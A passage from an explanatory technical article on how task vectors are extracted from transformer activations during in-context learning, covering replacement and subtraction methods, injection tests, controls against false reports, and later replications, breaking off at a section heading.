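# How task representations are extracted from transformer activations, and what each method can detect

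## What a task representation is and how its presence is tested

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, illustrate it with the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model can complete with "Yellow". The prompt doesn't name the task. Only the two input-output pairs, called demonstrations, indicate that the answer for "Corn", the query, should be a colour. A zero-shot prompt contains the query alone, "Corn →", and a plural or a French translation would complete it as well as "Yellow" does. The weights are the same for both prompts, so whatever indicates the task to be done must be in the activations, the numbers that the model computes while it processes a prompt. A task representation is the part of those activations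 that encodes the task.

Since 2023, researchers have built several methods for isolating that part. Some copy an activation, some subtract or sum activations, and some train a new vector. Almost all rely on the same test of success, which supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw.

### The hidden state as a running sum

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, splits a text into tokens (words, pieces of words, symbols such as the arrow) and holds one vector for each token. This vector is the token's hidden state. It passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the step at layer $\ell$ for the last token of the prompt as

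$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j=1}^{J} a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the state after the previous layer, $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's feed-forward network, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the $j$-th of the layer's $J$ attention heads. GPT-J, an open model, has 28 layers with 16 heads each, so the state after its last layer is the sum of the token's initial vector, 28 feed-forward outputs and 448 head outputs.

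A feed-forward network transforms one token's state at a time, while attention heads move information between tokens. So any information about apples and limes at the final arrow must have come through an attention head. The model also predicts the next word from the final arrow's last state, which makes that arrow an obvious place to look for the task encoding. The task token is the token where an experimenter reads out or writes in a task encoding. Because the state is a sum, an experimenter can also add a vector to it, and later layers receive that vector as they would the output of another head.

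### What counts as a task vector

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, give a definition general enough to cover most of the methods:

$$\tau = g(M(P)), \qquad P = [x_1, f(x_1), \ldots, x_k, f(x_k)]$$

A prompt $P$ contains $k$ demonstrations of a task $f$. The model $M$ produces activations $M(P)$ on this prompt, and an extractor $g$ turns them into one vector $\tau$, the task vector. Methods differ in which $g$ they use, and the simplest $g$ copies the hidden state of one token at one layer.

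$P$ stops before the query, so $\tau$ cannot contain the query. Hendel and colleagues need some word before their last arrow and use a dummy, "Plum", which may leave a trace of plums in the vector but none of corn. Not everyone is this strict. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) writes the vector as $v = f(x, Z)$, a function of the demonstrations $Z$ and also of the query $x$. (The $f$ there is the extractor.)

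Ilharco and colleagues coined "task vector" for a direction in weight space, the space of the model's parameters, and Hendel and colleagues knowingly reused the term for a vector in activation space. Changing the weights along such a direction affects the model on every prompt, whereas a vector in activation space affects a single run.

An extractor returns a vector whether or not the model has anything that deserves the name. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, complain that the usual constructions are largely ad hoc and that researchers validate them mainly by what happens after an intervention. Their own definition can fail to apply. For a known set of tasks, the vector of task $k$ is

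$$\theta_k = \lim_{t \to \infty} \big( \mathbb{E}[h_t \mid z = k] - \mu_t \big)$$

The vector for task $k$ is the average hidden state at position $t$ over contexts from that task, minus the average $\mu_t$ over all tasks, in the limit as the context grows. If the difference does not converge, the task has no vector. This definition requires the set of tasks to be specified beforehand, which is easy for a small model trained for the purpose and hard for a language model trained on the web.

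### The injection test

The standard test injects $\tau$ into a run on a zero-shot prompt and measures whether the model now does the task. Injection can mean either overwriting the task token's hidden state at some layer with $\tau$ or adding $\tau$ to that state. *Distributional Alignment* writes the addition as $h_{tv} = h_{zs} + v$. Overwriting an activation in one run with an activation from another is called patching.

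Yang and colleagues compare three losses, each a measure of the gap between the model's output and the correct output $f(x_{\text{test}})$:

- $\ell(f(x_{\text{test}}), M(P_{\text{query}}))$, from the query alone, which is the zero-shot floor
- $\ell(f(x_{\text{test}}), M(P_k))$, from the demonstrations and the query together, which is the full in-context score
- $\ell(f(x_{\text{test}}), M(P_{\text{query}}; \tau))$, from the query alone with $\tau$ injected

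They count a task vector as present when the score after injecting it is close to the in-context score and better than the zero-shot score. When the outputs are words, they use accuracy instead of loss. Injection accuracy is how often the model does the task on a zero-shot prompt after the vector is injected.

Accuracy after injecting a vector should be compared with accuracy both with demonstrations and on the bare query. The vectors in Hendel and colleagues' experiments recover most of the in-context accuracy on average. One of their tasks is to return the first letter of a list. LLaMA 7B scores 0.98 on this task after injection and 1.00 with demonstrations, but it already scores 0.87 on the bare query, so injection adds only 0.11. (The 30B model scores 0.96 on the bare query.) When the task is to return the last letter, injection raises LLaMA 7B's score from 0.03 to 1.00. The injected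 scores on the two tasks are almost equal, but the last-letter score is much stronger evidence that the vector represents the task.

Accuracies from different papers are not directly comparable either. Todd and colleagues keep only the queries that the model answers correctly after ten demonstrations, so their accuracies are shares of the queries it could already answer in context. Hendel and colleagues report in-context accuracy alongside accuracy after injection, so readers have to calculate the ratio themselves.

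The test also leaves the layer open. Yang and colleagues choose it by taking $N$ demonstration prompts for the same task, each with its own test query, and finding the layer whose vectors give the lowest total loss:

$$l^\star = \arg\min_{l} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell\Big(f(x_{\text{test}}^{j}),\; M\big(P_{\text{query}}^{j};\, g(M(P^{j}), l)\big)\Big)$$

The prompts used to choose the layer should be different from the ones that produce the final score. If the best of 32 layers is chosen on the same prompts, the score is the maximum of 32 tries, and a few tries will look good by luck. Hendel and colleagues therefore pick the layer on a development set. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the best accuracy across all layers and at least eight injection strengths, or at least 256 settings on a 32-layer model, so its figures are best cases. Todd and colleagues avoid the search in their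 main comparison by injecting at about a third of the model's depth.

### Decodable, sufficient, used

After a successful injection, saying that the model represents the task in the injected vector can mean that the task can be decoded from the vector, that the vector is sufficient to make the model do the task, or that the model uses the vector when it runs without intervention. Each claim needs its own test.

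A task is decodable if a classifier can tell from the hidden state which task the prompt demonstrates. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) measures decodability as the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each state by the most similar states whose tasks are known. Hendel and colleagues provide the same kind of evidence by plotting 50 vectors per task and showing that the tasks form separate clusters. This is fairly weak evidence for a task representation, because a classifier can tell tasks apart by differences in the input alone. A prompt full of country names and a prompt full of verbs will leave different hidden states whatever the model does with them.

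Injection tests whether a vector is sufficient to make a model perform a task, and it can succeed even when a decoder cannot recover the correct answer from the model's activations. Nadaf injected vectors into six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 tasks. In 10 of the 72 model-task combinations, injection worked although the correct answer was not readable at any layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an intermediate state. When the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was tested on naming capitals, injection at layer 4 reached an accuracy of 0.880, but the correct capital was among the lens's top ten predictions in at most 5.6 percent of cases.

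Reading this as "sufficient but not decodable" in the sense above would be wrong, because the lens decodes the answer, while the claim is about the task.

A vector that sets the model to look up a capital need not contain the word "Paris". Part of the gap between the two scores may also come from the scoring rules. Nadaf counts an injection as successful if the right string appears anywhere in up to five generated tokens, but counts the lens as successful only if the answer's first token ranks in the top ten.

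Whether the model uses the state depends on what happens in ordinary runs, with the demonstrations in place. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Copying an activation from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the corrupted run into the intact one tests whether the behaviour needs it. In the guide's toy circuit for the words "Nobel" and "Peace", restoring finds one neuron, while corrupting finds that neuron, an attention head and the word embeddings. The injection test only restores, so it cannot show that the behaviour needs the state. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) concludes that a successful patch identifies one sufficient way to control the behaviour, and that other components might work equally well.

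*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how injecting a direction can change the model's output even if that direction plays no part in the model's own computation. Suppose the hidden states of tasks A and B differ by an amount $d$ along a unit direction $u$, and that nothing in the later layers depends on $u$. Let $w$ be a unit direction at right angles to $u$ that strongly affects the output, but along which the two states are equal. In ordinary runs, neither direction determines whether the model performs A or B. The states differ by $d/\sqrt{2}$ along the mixture $v = (u + w)/\sqrt{2}$, so patching along $v$ moves the B state by $\tfrac{d}{2}u + \tfrac{d}{2}w$. The movement along $w$ changes the output, so $v$ appears to carry the task. Copying a whole hidden state is less exposed to this problem than patching along a computed or trained direction, because the model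 itself produced that state.

Removing a task representation is the more direct test of whether the model uses it. Yan and colleagues trained small transformers on synthetic tasks, such as predicting the rolls of a biased die, and deleted the part of the hidden states that lay in the span of the task vectors. On the main training tasks, the resulting loss was between 84 and 211 percent of the improvement that context had brought (above 100 percent, the model does worse than with no context). On tasks outside the training set, the loss was at most 13 percent, so the deletion had not simply broken the model. Their evidence from pretrained language models is only observational. Hendel and colleagues' closest test is a conflict experiment, in which the prompt demonstrates one task, the injected vector comes from another, and the model mostly performs the injected task. This is stronger evidence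 of what an inserted state can do than success on an empty prompt, but it doesn't establish how much the model depends on its own state.

### Misses, false reports and controls

A method can miss a task encoding. Most extractors read one token at one layer, but the encoding may be at another token, spread over several layers, or in a form that no single vector captures. Yang and colleagues compared several extractors in small models. They found the task encoded at the output tokens under one prompt format, but nowhere they looked under two others. In their deeper models, no single layer stood out. They suspect that a deeper model may solve the problem directly, with less need to store the task, in which case finding no encoding is partly correct.

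Yan and colleagues give a clearer example of the same ambiguity. They hid a string of balanced brackets in sequences of random tokens and trained a model to near-optimal loss. The model's hidden states encoded the whole history of brackets so far, with no compact summary that could serve as a task vector. Someone who injected a vector there and saw no effect could correctly conclude that the model had no task vector, but not that it had failed to pick up the structure.

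The opposite error is to report a task representation when the vector may contain only something simpler, such as the answer format (one word after an arrow) or the set of labels. In the opening example, a vector that only made colour words more likely would produce "Yellow" for "Corn" some of the time. The baselines of Todd and colleagues show how much this can matter. On six tasks, GPT-J answers 5.5 percent of zero-shot queries correctly, and 39.1 percent when the prompt contains demonstrations with shuffled labels, in which inputs and outputs no longer match. A vector that contained only what those shuffled prompts provide could therefore score far above the zero-shot baseline.

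Todd and colleagues also tested the label set directly. They decoded each of their vectors into a distribution over words, then built a new vector to match only the 100 most probable words. For antonyms, the new vector reached 4.8 percent accuracy, compared with 48.2 percent for the original. For capitals, it reached 58.1 percent compared with 83.2, with a large spread between runs, so a list of likely capitals accounts for a good part of the original vector's effect on that task.

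The remaining risk is that the query used for extraction leaks its answer into the vector. If the vector is extracted at the last arrow, after "Corn", and the test query is also "Corn", the vector may already contain the answer, "Yellow". Injecting it could then produce that answer even if the vector doesn't represent the task. Using a dummy query during extraction prevents this, as does testing one vector on many queries.

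Three controls deal with most of the other false reports:

- A random vector of the same length, injected at the same token. It shows how much any disturbance of that size would do. It should get the same search over layers and strengths as the real vector, or the comparison favours the real one.
- Another task's vector. If it works as well, the effect is not specific to the task. The comparison is sharpest when both tasks share inputs and labels, like returning the first and the last letter of a list, because format and label set then cancel out. In one of their small-model experiments Yan and colleagues assigned the right set of vectors to the wrong tasks, and the outputs stayed clearly further from the target (a divergence of 0.14 to 0.20, against 0.06 with the right assignment).
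- Shuffled labels. A vector from demonstrations with shuffled labels keeps the format and the label set and loses the pairing between input and output.

Shuffling labels is also a useful control for decoders. Nadaf trained a small network to read an object's colour from hidden states, and the right colour was among its top ten guesses 82 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. The same network trained on randomly reassigned colours scored 88 to 99 percent. There are so few colours that ten guesses cover most of them, so the original scores were not evidence that the hidden states of any of the six models encoded colour.

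Shuffled labels are a strict control and may be too strict. The labels still come from the task's own outputs, and Todd and colleagues point out that a model can infer some tasks even from wrong pairings, such as a list of countries matched with the wrong capitals. A vector from such a prompt may therefore contain some information about the task, and an experimenter who used it as a baseline would understate how much the vector from correctly labeled prompts contains.

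## Replacing the hidden state at the task token

The simplest extraction method copies one hidden state from the model's run on a prompt with demonstrations into its run on a prompt without them. Hendel and colleagues designed it in 2023 to support a claim about how in-context learning works.

### One run split into two steps

Let $S$ be the demonstrations, $x$ the query, and $T([S, x])$ the transformer's output when it reads both. The claim is that for many tasks

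$$T([S, x]) = f(x; \mathcal{A}(S))$$

The function $\mathcal{A}$ turns the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$ without using the query, and the function $f$ then applies $\theta$ to the query without using the demonstrations. A linear classifier, $h(x; \theta) = \theta \cdot x$, works this way, because training condenses the data into $\theta$ and the classifier then needs only $\theta$ to handle new inputs. A nearest-neighbour method instead compares every new input with the stored examples. The transformer architecture allows either approach, because attention heads can read both the demonstrations and the query in every layer.

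Hendel and colleagues propose that the split happens at the last arrow, where the first $L$ layers compute $\theta$ and the remaining layers apply it. An ordinary run can't confirm this, because information leaks in both directions. The first $L$ layers can read the query while they build the arrow's state, and the later layers can go back to the demonstrations. The procedure closes both leaks:

1. Run the model on the demonstrations, a dummy query $x'$ and an arrow: "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
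2. Copy the arrow's hidden state after layer $L$. This is $\theta$.
3. Run the model on the real query and an arrow, "Corn →", with no demonstrations.
4. At layer $L$ of this run, overwrite the arrow's state with $\theta$. Let the remaining layers finish and read off the predicted word.

The dummy query keeps "Corn" out of $\theta$. Because the zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, information about the task can reach the later layers only through $\theta$. Any other symbol could replace the arrow in that prompt, since the overwriting removes all information about it. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking the arrow's attention to the query during extraction instead of using a dummy query, but got poor results, perhaps because an arrow with no readable word before it is too unlike anything in the training text.

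By layer $L$ of the zero-shot run, the arrow's state may already contain information about "Corn". Replacing that state with $\theta$ erases this information, but the final score doesn't show the loss. The model can still answer because the states of the query's own tokens are intact and attention heads above layer $L$ can read them again.

This should limit the layers at which the method works. If $L$ is too low, the arrow's hidden state in the demonstration run doesn't yet encode the task. If $L$ is too high, too few layers remain to retrieve the query again and compute the answer. Consistent with this, average accuracy in LLaMA models with 32, 40 and 60 layers peaks at a similar intermediate layer, and the curves for the other models also look alike across sizes. But accuracy at a late layer could be low either because $\theta$ doesn't encode the task or because the arrow's hidden state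 no longer contains the query, and the curve doesn't show which.

### Results on eighteen tasks

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks on seven open models, all from 2023 or earlier: LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B, GPT-J 6B, and Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B. Six tasks are algorithmic and involve letters, such as giving the next letter or the upper-case form. Four translate single words between English and French or Spanish. Four are linguistic, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form, and four require factual knowledge, such as naming a country's capital. Every answer is a single token.

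Injection kept around 80 to 90 percent of the in-context accuracy, while the bare query reached only 10 to 20 percent. For LLaMA 7B, the per-task scores average 0.13 on the bare query, 0.76 after injection and 0.84 with demonstrations, so the vector recovers about 89 percent of the gain from demonstrations.

Individual results vary considerably around the averages. On "next letter", five of the seven models do better with the vector than with the demonstrations (Pythia 12B scores 0.96 with the vector and 0.76 with the demonstrations). The other letters in the demonstrations may cause mistakes that the model doesn't make on a bare query.

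Pythia 2.8B translates from Spanish into English almost as well with the vector as with demonstrations (0.76 and 0.82), but much worse from English into Spanish (0.26 and 0.76). The model can produce the Spanish words when it is given demonstrations, so the method misses something that the demonstrations provide. LLaMA 7B has no such gap (0.78 with the vector and 0.76 with demonstrations).

Injection does not reliably work better in larger models either. It works perfectly in LLaMA 7B when the task is to return the last letter of a list, but the score drops to 0.70 in the 13B model and 0.64 in the 30B model, although both score above 0.9 with demonstrations. Someone who tested only the 30B model would conclude that its hidden state at the arrow represents this task rather poorly, but the score could also be low because the larger model stores the task in a way that a copied state captures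 less well.

### When the prompt and the vector disagree

The procedure shows that a model can perform a task from $\theta$ alone. In an ordinary run, however, the demonstrations are still in the prompt, and the later layers might attend to them directly. Hendel and colleagues tested this with a conflict experiment, in which the prompt demonstrates task A and the injected vector represents task B. They chose pairs of tasks with the same kind of input, so that every query has an answer under both tasks. For example, if the demonstrations map each letter to the next one and the query is "f", task A gives "g", while an injected upper-case vector should give "F".

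| Task A, in the prompt | Task B, in the injected vector | Accuracy on A without injection | Accuracy on B with injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last of a list | First of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | Present to "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The model mostly does the injected task in all three pairs, but the pairs are not equally informative. On a bare query, the LLaMA models already return the first letter of a list most of the time. An injection that only erased "return the last letter" could send the model back to this default, which would look like successful injection of "return the first letter". Injecting the arrow's state from a bare query would show how often that happens. The other two pairs don't have this problem, since none of the seven models ever gives an upper-case letter or an "-ing" form on a bare query.

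The scores on task B also don't show what the model does when a vector fails. In the 23 percent of cases where the upper-case vector fails, the model may be following the demonstrations or producing something unrelated to either task. Hendel and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations still in the prompt may cause some of the failures.

"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" concludes that the model mainly relies on $\theta$ and largely disregards the demonstrations. The experiment supports a somewhat weaker claim, that $\theta$ overrides the demonstrations. An attention head determines what to read by comparing other tokens with the current state of the token it serves, so replacing the arrow's state with $\theta$ also changes what the later heads read. In an ordinary run, those heads might well return to the demonstrations. After the replacement, they may stop doing so only because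 the new state directs them elsewhere. A more direct test would block the later layers' access to the demonstrations without changing the arrow's state.

### Stability and readable words

If $\theta$ represents the task, it shouldn't depend much on which demonstrations or which dummy query produced it. Hendel and colleagues plotted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, changing the demonstrations and the dummy query each time. The vectors form separate clusters by task on a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together, and tasks of the same category tend to be neighbours. Measured distances also show that vectors of the same task lie closer to each other than to vectors of other tasks. Differences in input can't explain all of these clusters, because some tasks share their inputs. For example, one task turns present-tense verbs into past forms and another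 turns them into "-ing" forms. Differences in the labels could still explain the clusters, because a prompt in which every second word ends in "-ing" is easy to tell apart from one full of past forms, whether or not the model has formed a rule.

The same data suggest that the dummy query leaves only a modest residue, but they don't measure it, since the demonstrations changed along with the dummy. A simple model shows what averaging can do about the residue. Suppose that the arrow's state is a task part $t$ plus a part $r(x')$ that depends on the dummy. Averaging over $N$ dummies gives

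$$\bar\theta = t + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x'_i)$$

Averaging over $N$ dummies shrinks the part of $r$ that varies independently between them roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, but keeps whatever they all have in common. If the dummies are a hundred fruits, the average mostly removes what is specific to "plum" and keeps what the fruits share. For a task about the colours of fruit, it would be hard to say whether that shared part is residue or part of the task.

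Hendel and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the vector $\theta$ and looked at the words it ranks highest. For French-to-English translation in LLaMA 13B, "English" comes ninth and "translate" sixteenth. For the "previous letter" task, the top ten include "alphabet" and "preceding". These words describe the rule rather than any particular answer. None of them occurs in the prompts, so the model must have added them.

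The evidence varies a lot between models. In GPT-J, the top words are "getting", "storing" and "working" for the "-ing" task, and "London", "Paris" and "New" for capitals. These are possible answers, and a vector that contained only the label set would produce the same list. In Pythia 12B, the top words for French-to-English are "in", "and" and single letters, yet injecting the vector raises accuracy on that task from 0.14 to 0.68, compared with 0.80 with demonstrations. A vector can therefore work without containing a readable description of its task, so failing to find one is very weak evidence that the vector doesn't encode the task. Finding one is at most suggestive, partly because someone has to decide which words count as descriptions after seeing the list, which for French-to-English in LLaMA 13B starts with "Mason".

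### Prompts that mix several tasks

*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai et al., 2024) studied prompts whose demonstrations follow several rules at once, whereas writing $\theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$ suggests that a prompt has one rule and the vector encodes it. One prompt contains two-digit additions in random order, 20 each with the sum written in digits, English, French and Spanish, and ends with "91 + 83 →". Llama-3 70B splits its probability among the four correct answers, giving one 0.52 and the others between 0.11 and 0.22 each.

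A model can split its probability between two tasks without having trained on prompts that mix them. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model to retrieve a character from a string, with only one retrieval task in each training prompt. When half of the demonstrations in a test prompt returned the second character and half the sixth, the model gave each answer a probability of about 0.5.

Xiong and colleagues applied a variant of Hendel's method to Llama-3 8B to see what happens to the task vector when a prompt mixes tasks. They used real queries instead of a dummy query and averaged the state at the final equals sign over 100 prompts with 60 demonstrations each. Patching worked best at layer 14 for tasks about copying or adding two numbers, and at layer 19 for writing numbers in French, German or Italian. When half the demonstrations came from each of two tasks, the vector lay roughly on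 the line between the two single-task vectors. With an equal mixture of three tasks, it lay near the middle of the three single-task vectors.

The plot is a projection onto two axes chosen by linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding the directions that best separate known groups. The state has thousands of other dimensions, where the mixed vectors could differ from any blend of the single ones without changing the plot.

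Injection offers a better test. Xiong and colleagues blended two single-task vectors,

$$V_\lambda = \lambda V_1 + (1 - \lambda) V_2,$$

patched $V_\lambda$ into zero-shot runs with 100 different queries, and recorded the probability of each task's answer as $\lambda$ went from 0 to 1. Both answers received substantial probability, so a blended vector does make the model spread its output over two tasks. The match with real mixed prompts was only partial. The blends put more probability on irrelevant outputs, and the two answers followed $\lambda$ less closely than they follow the mixture of demonstrations in a real prompt. With German and Italian, the irrelevant outputs took up a large share, although the two correct answers usually remained the most likely ones. Something other than the position between two vectors must also matter when the prompt itself is mixed.

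These results show a limitation of scoring by injection accuracy, which counts only the model's most likely answer. A vector that encodes 60 percent German and 40 percent Italian could be mistaken for a purely German one. Comparing the probabilities of all candidate answers might reveal the second task. Blending may also occur when a prompt demonstrates only one task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that even an ordinary task vector is a linear combination of the prompt's demonstrations, which may help explain why single vectors struggle with two-way mappings.

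### Later replications

The 2023 experiments used small sets of word puzzles and models that are now several generations old. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* repeats the replacement procedure on five models and eight text-classification datasets, with 30 demonstrations per prompt and the layer chosen separately for each task. The table compares its averages with those of LLaMA 7B on Hendel's tasks. "Share of gain" is the improvement over the bare query from injection, divided by the improvement over the bare query from demonstrations.

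| Model and tasks | Bare query (%) | After replacement (%) | With demonstrations (%) | Share of accuracy | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, 18 word tasks | 13 | 76 | 84 | 91% | 89% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, classification | 60.4 | 65.8 | 75.9 | 87% | 35% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, classification | 59.2 | 69.4 | 83.0 | 84% | 43% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, classification | 63.5 | 70.8 | 82.7 | 86% | 38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, classification | 58.2 | 68.9 | 84.7 | 81% | 40% |
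| Qwen-3-8B, classification | 69.7 | 75.5 | 85.8 | 88% | 36% |

The old result holds up well when measured as a share of in-context accuracy, with all five models keeping 81 to 88 percent. But they recover only 35 to 43 percent of the gain. The tasks are the more likely cause of the difference. Several of these datasets have only two labels, so guessing already scores about half, and a vector can keep most of the accuracy while adding little. The age of the model doesn't explain it, since LLaMA-2-7B also dates from 2023 and has the lowest share.

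The results again vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On SST-2, a set of positive and negative film reviews, replacement raises Qwen-2.5-7B from 54.8 to 93.8 percent, close to the 94.4 percent it reaches with demonstrations. On Subj, where the model must separate subjective from objective sentences, replacement raises it only from 48.8 to 55.0 percent, compared with 89.7 percent with demonstrations. Models have seen many film reviews, so a hint about the kind of answer wanted may be enough for sentiment. Subj probably requires more of the information that demonstrations give about the boundary between the two classes. Models may also spread the encoding of classification tasks over several tokens.

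Extra data helps only a little. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, going from 10 to 30 demonstrations raises the average accuracy after replacement from 70.0 to 70.8 percent. Using 256 labeled examples instead of 32 to choose the layer brings it to 72.3 percent. All three figures are far below the 82.7 percent the model reaches with in-context learning, so a noisy vector or a badly chosen layer is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

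The single-token answers in the original experiments raise another doubt. The model predicts the whole answer from the arrow, which favors a method that changes one state there. In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used Hendel's task vectors as a baseline on longer answers. They are a different group from the one behind the mixed prompts. They gave eight demonstrations to instruction-tuned Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and searched every layer for the best place to inject the vector. Three of their tasks take a sequence of 5 to 12 letters and return it in upper case, in reverse order, or without repeated letters.

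| Task | With demonstrations (%) | With a task vector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English to French, one word | 66–71 | 30–53 |
| Singular to plural | 73–83 | 49–75 |
| Upper case, 5–12 letters | 100 | 87–95 |
| Reverse, 5–12 letters | 22–67 | 1–9 |
| Remove repeated letters | 24–77 | 0–9 |

The ranges cover four models. Bare-query accuracy is zero on the letter tasks and at most 11 percent on the other two, so nearly all of the success on upper case and plurals comes from the vector. The method therefore still works in newer models, and a long answer does not by itself make it fail. Upper case may be an easy test, however, because after the first capital letter the context contains the lower-case input and the start of its upper-case copy, which may be enough for the model to continue without further help from the vector.

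Reversing letters and removing repeated ones are harder, because each output letter depends on the positions of other letters. When Xiong and colleagues raised the number of prompts used to estimate the vector from 8 to 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose only from 5.5 to 6.3 percent on reversal and stayed at 2.3 percent on removing repeats.

Their own method, the Task Operator, reproduces the effect of the demonstrations on the attention heads at every token: the fixed template words such as "Output:", the letters of the query, and the letters of the answer as the model generates them. With the intervention applied at all of these tokens, Qwen3-4B reverses 39 percent of sequences. When they restricted it to the template words, reversal fell to 8 percent, while conversion to upper case stayed at 100 percent. This suggests that much of what the demonstrations contribute to reversal enters at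 the letters themselves, where a vector written into one template token has no direct effect.

Hendel and colleagues left open whether their findings extend to arithmetic reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, how much a task vector helps depends heavily on the model. It raises Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 58.8 to 73.7 percent, roughly half the way to the 90.8 percent the model reaches with demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B gains 42 points from demonstrations but only 3 from the vector.

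Both sets of later results come from papers that proposed a competing method, and researchers seldom take as much care with a baseline as with their own method. This is unlikely to explain the failures on reversal and repeated letters, because they are so large. The middling figures, such as those for translation, are less reliable, because a different prompt template or dummy query could plausibly change them by several points.

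## Subtracting the state produced by an uninformative context

Replacement copies everything in the arrow's hidden state, including the fact that the token is an arrow, its position in the prompt and any trace of the dummy query. It also erases whatever the arrow's state in the new run already contained about "Corn". Subtraction is an attempt to avoid both problems. The experimenter records the task token's state twice at the same layer, once after demonstrations and once in an uninformative context, meaning a prompt that doesn't reveal the task. The difference vector is

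$$\Delta h = h(\text{with demonstrations}) - h(\text{uninformative context})$$

In the new run, the experimenter adds $\Delta h$ to the task token's state instead of overwriting that state.

### What cancels and what has to add up

Suppose that the arrow's state after demonstrations $S$ and a query $x$ is a sum of three parts:

$$h(S, x) = c + t(S) + q(x)$$

Here $t$ encodes the task, $q$ encodes the query, and $c$ is everything that stays the same across prompts, such as the identity of the token. On the bare query, the state is $c + q(x)$. If both recordings use the same query $x'$, then

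$$\Delta h = [c + t(S) + q(x')] - [c + q(x')] = t(S)$$

Adding this to the state for a new query $x$ gives $c + q(x) + t(S)$, which is the state the model would have if the demonstrations came before $x$.

The subtraction works only if $c$ is the same in both recordings. It is not exactly the same when the baseline is the bare query, because the arrow in "Plum →" comes almost at the start of the prompt, while the last arrow after ten demonstrations comes dozens of tokens later. $\Delta h$ therefore still contains anything the state encodes about position, or about ten earlier pairs in the same format.

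The more doubtful assumption is that task and query contribute separately. By the middle layers, the model may have begun to combine them, which adds a fourth part $i(S, x)$ that depends on both. The difference is then $t(S) + i(S, x')$. If the task is to name capitals and $x'$ is "France", $i$ may already contain some of "Paris", and adding $\Delta h$ to a run on "Germany" would then push the model towards the wrong capital. Averaging the differences over many queries would still leave the average of $i$, which might be a general push towards capital cities. The assumption applies only to the layer where the experimenter injects the vector, so later layers can process the sum non-linearly without violating it.

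### An example with two numbers

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the first for the task and the second for the query. The state with demonstrations is $(4, 1)$ and the baseline for the same query is $(1, 1)$, so $\Delta h = (3, 0)$. On a new query, the state without demonstrations is $(1, -2)$.

| Method | Calculation | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | overwrite with (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
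| Subtraction | (1, −2) + (3, 0) | (4, −2) |
| Adding the raw state | (1, −2) + (4, 1) | (5, −1) |

If the task and query components are additive, putting the demonstrations before the new query would have produced the state $(4, -2)$, and only subtraction reproduces it. Replacement gives the correct task component but keeps the old query's 1 instead of the new query's −2. This may do little harm, because later heads can read the query again. Adding the raw state makes the task component too large and mixes the two queries.

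Subtraction fails in this example if the task is antonyms and, by this layer, the demonstrations have already caused the model to flip the sign of the query's number. The state with demonstrations is then $(4, -1)$, so $\Delta h = (3, -2)$. Adding this to the new query's state gives $(4, -4)$, whereas the model would have reached $(4, 2)$ from demonstrations. The injected state is further from the correct one than if the second number had stayed at −2. Averaging $\Delta h$ over queries whose numbers are centred on zero brings it back to $(3, 0)$, which leaves the flip to the later layers, and they may or may not be able to do it.

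### When subtraction is the same as replacement

Let $e$ be the state that the experimenter edits, $b$ the baseline and $h$ the state with demonstrations. Adding the difference gives

$$e + (h - b) = h + (e - b)$$

So subtraction gives the same result as replacement plus the gap between the state being edited and the baseline. In the two-number example, this gap is $(0, -3)$, the difference between the new query and the old one. If the baseline is the state being edited, the gap is zero and the two methods are identical. Rescaling the difference by a factor $\alpha$ makes the methods differ, even when $e = b$. The result is then $(1-\alpha)b + \alpha h$, a blend of the old state and the copied one.

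In the main prompt format for the small models that Yang and colleagues trained, the task token is a special symbol at the very beginning, followed by the query. Each token's state in these models depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the symbol's state is the same whatever query follows. They take $h$ from an output token in the demonstrations, subtract a baseline taken from the test prompt itself, and add the difference to the symbol's state. Because the baseline equals the state being edited, their replacement and subtraction methods must give the same result whenever they use the same layer and don't rescale. This is an inference from their definitions rather than something they measured. If it is right, similar scores for the two methods in that format would not be evidence about whether subtraction helps.

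The methods give different results when the task token follows the query and the baseline comes from a different query or from an average over many prompts. Most experiments on language models use this setup.

### Adding a state with nothing subtracted

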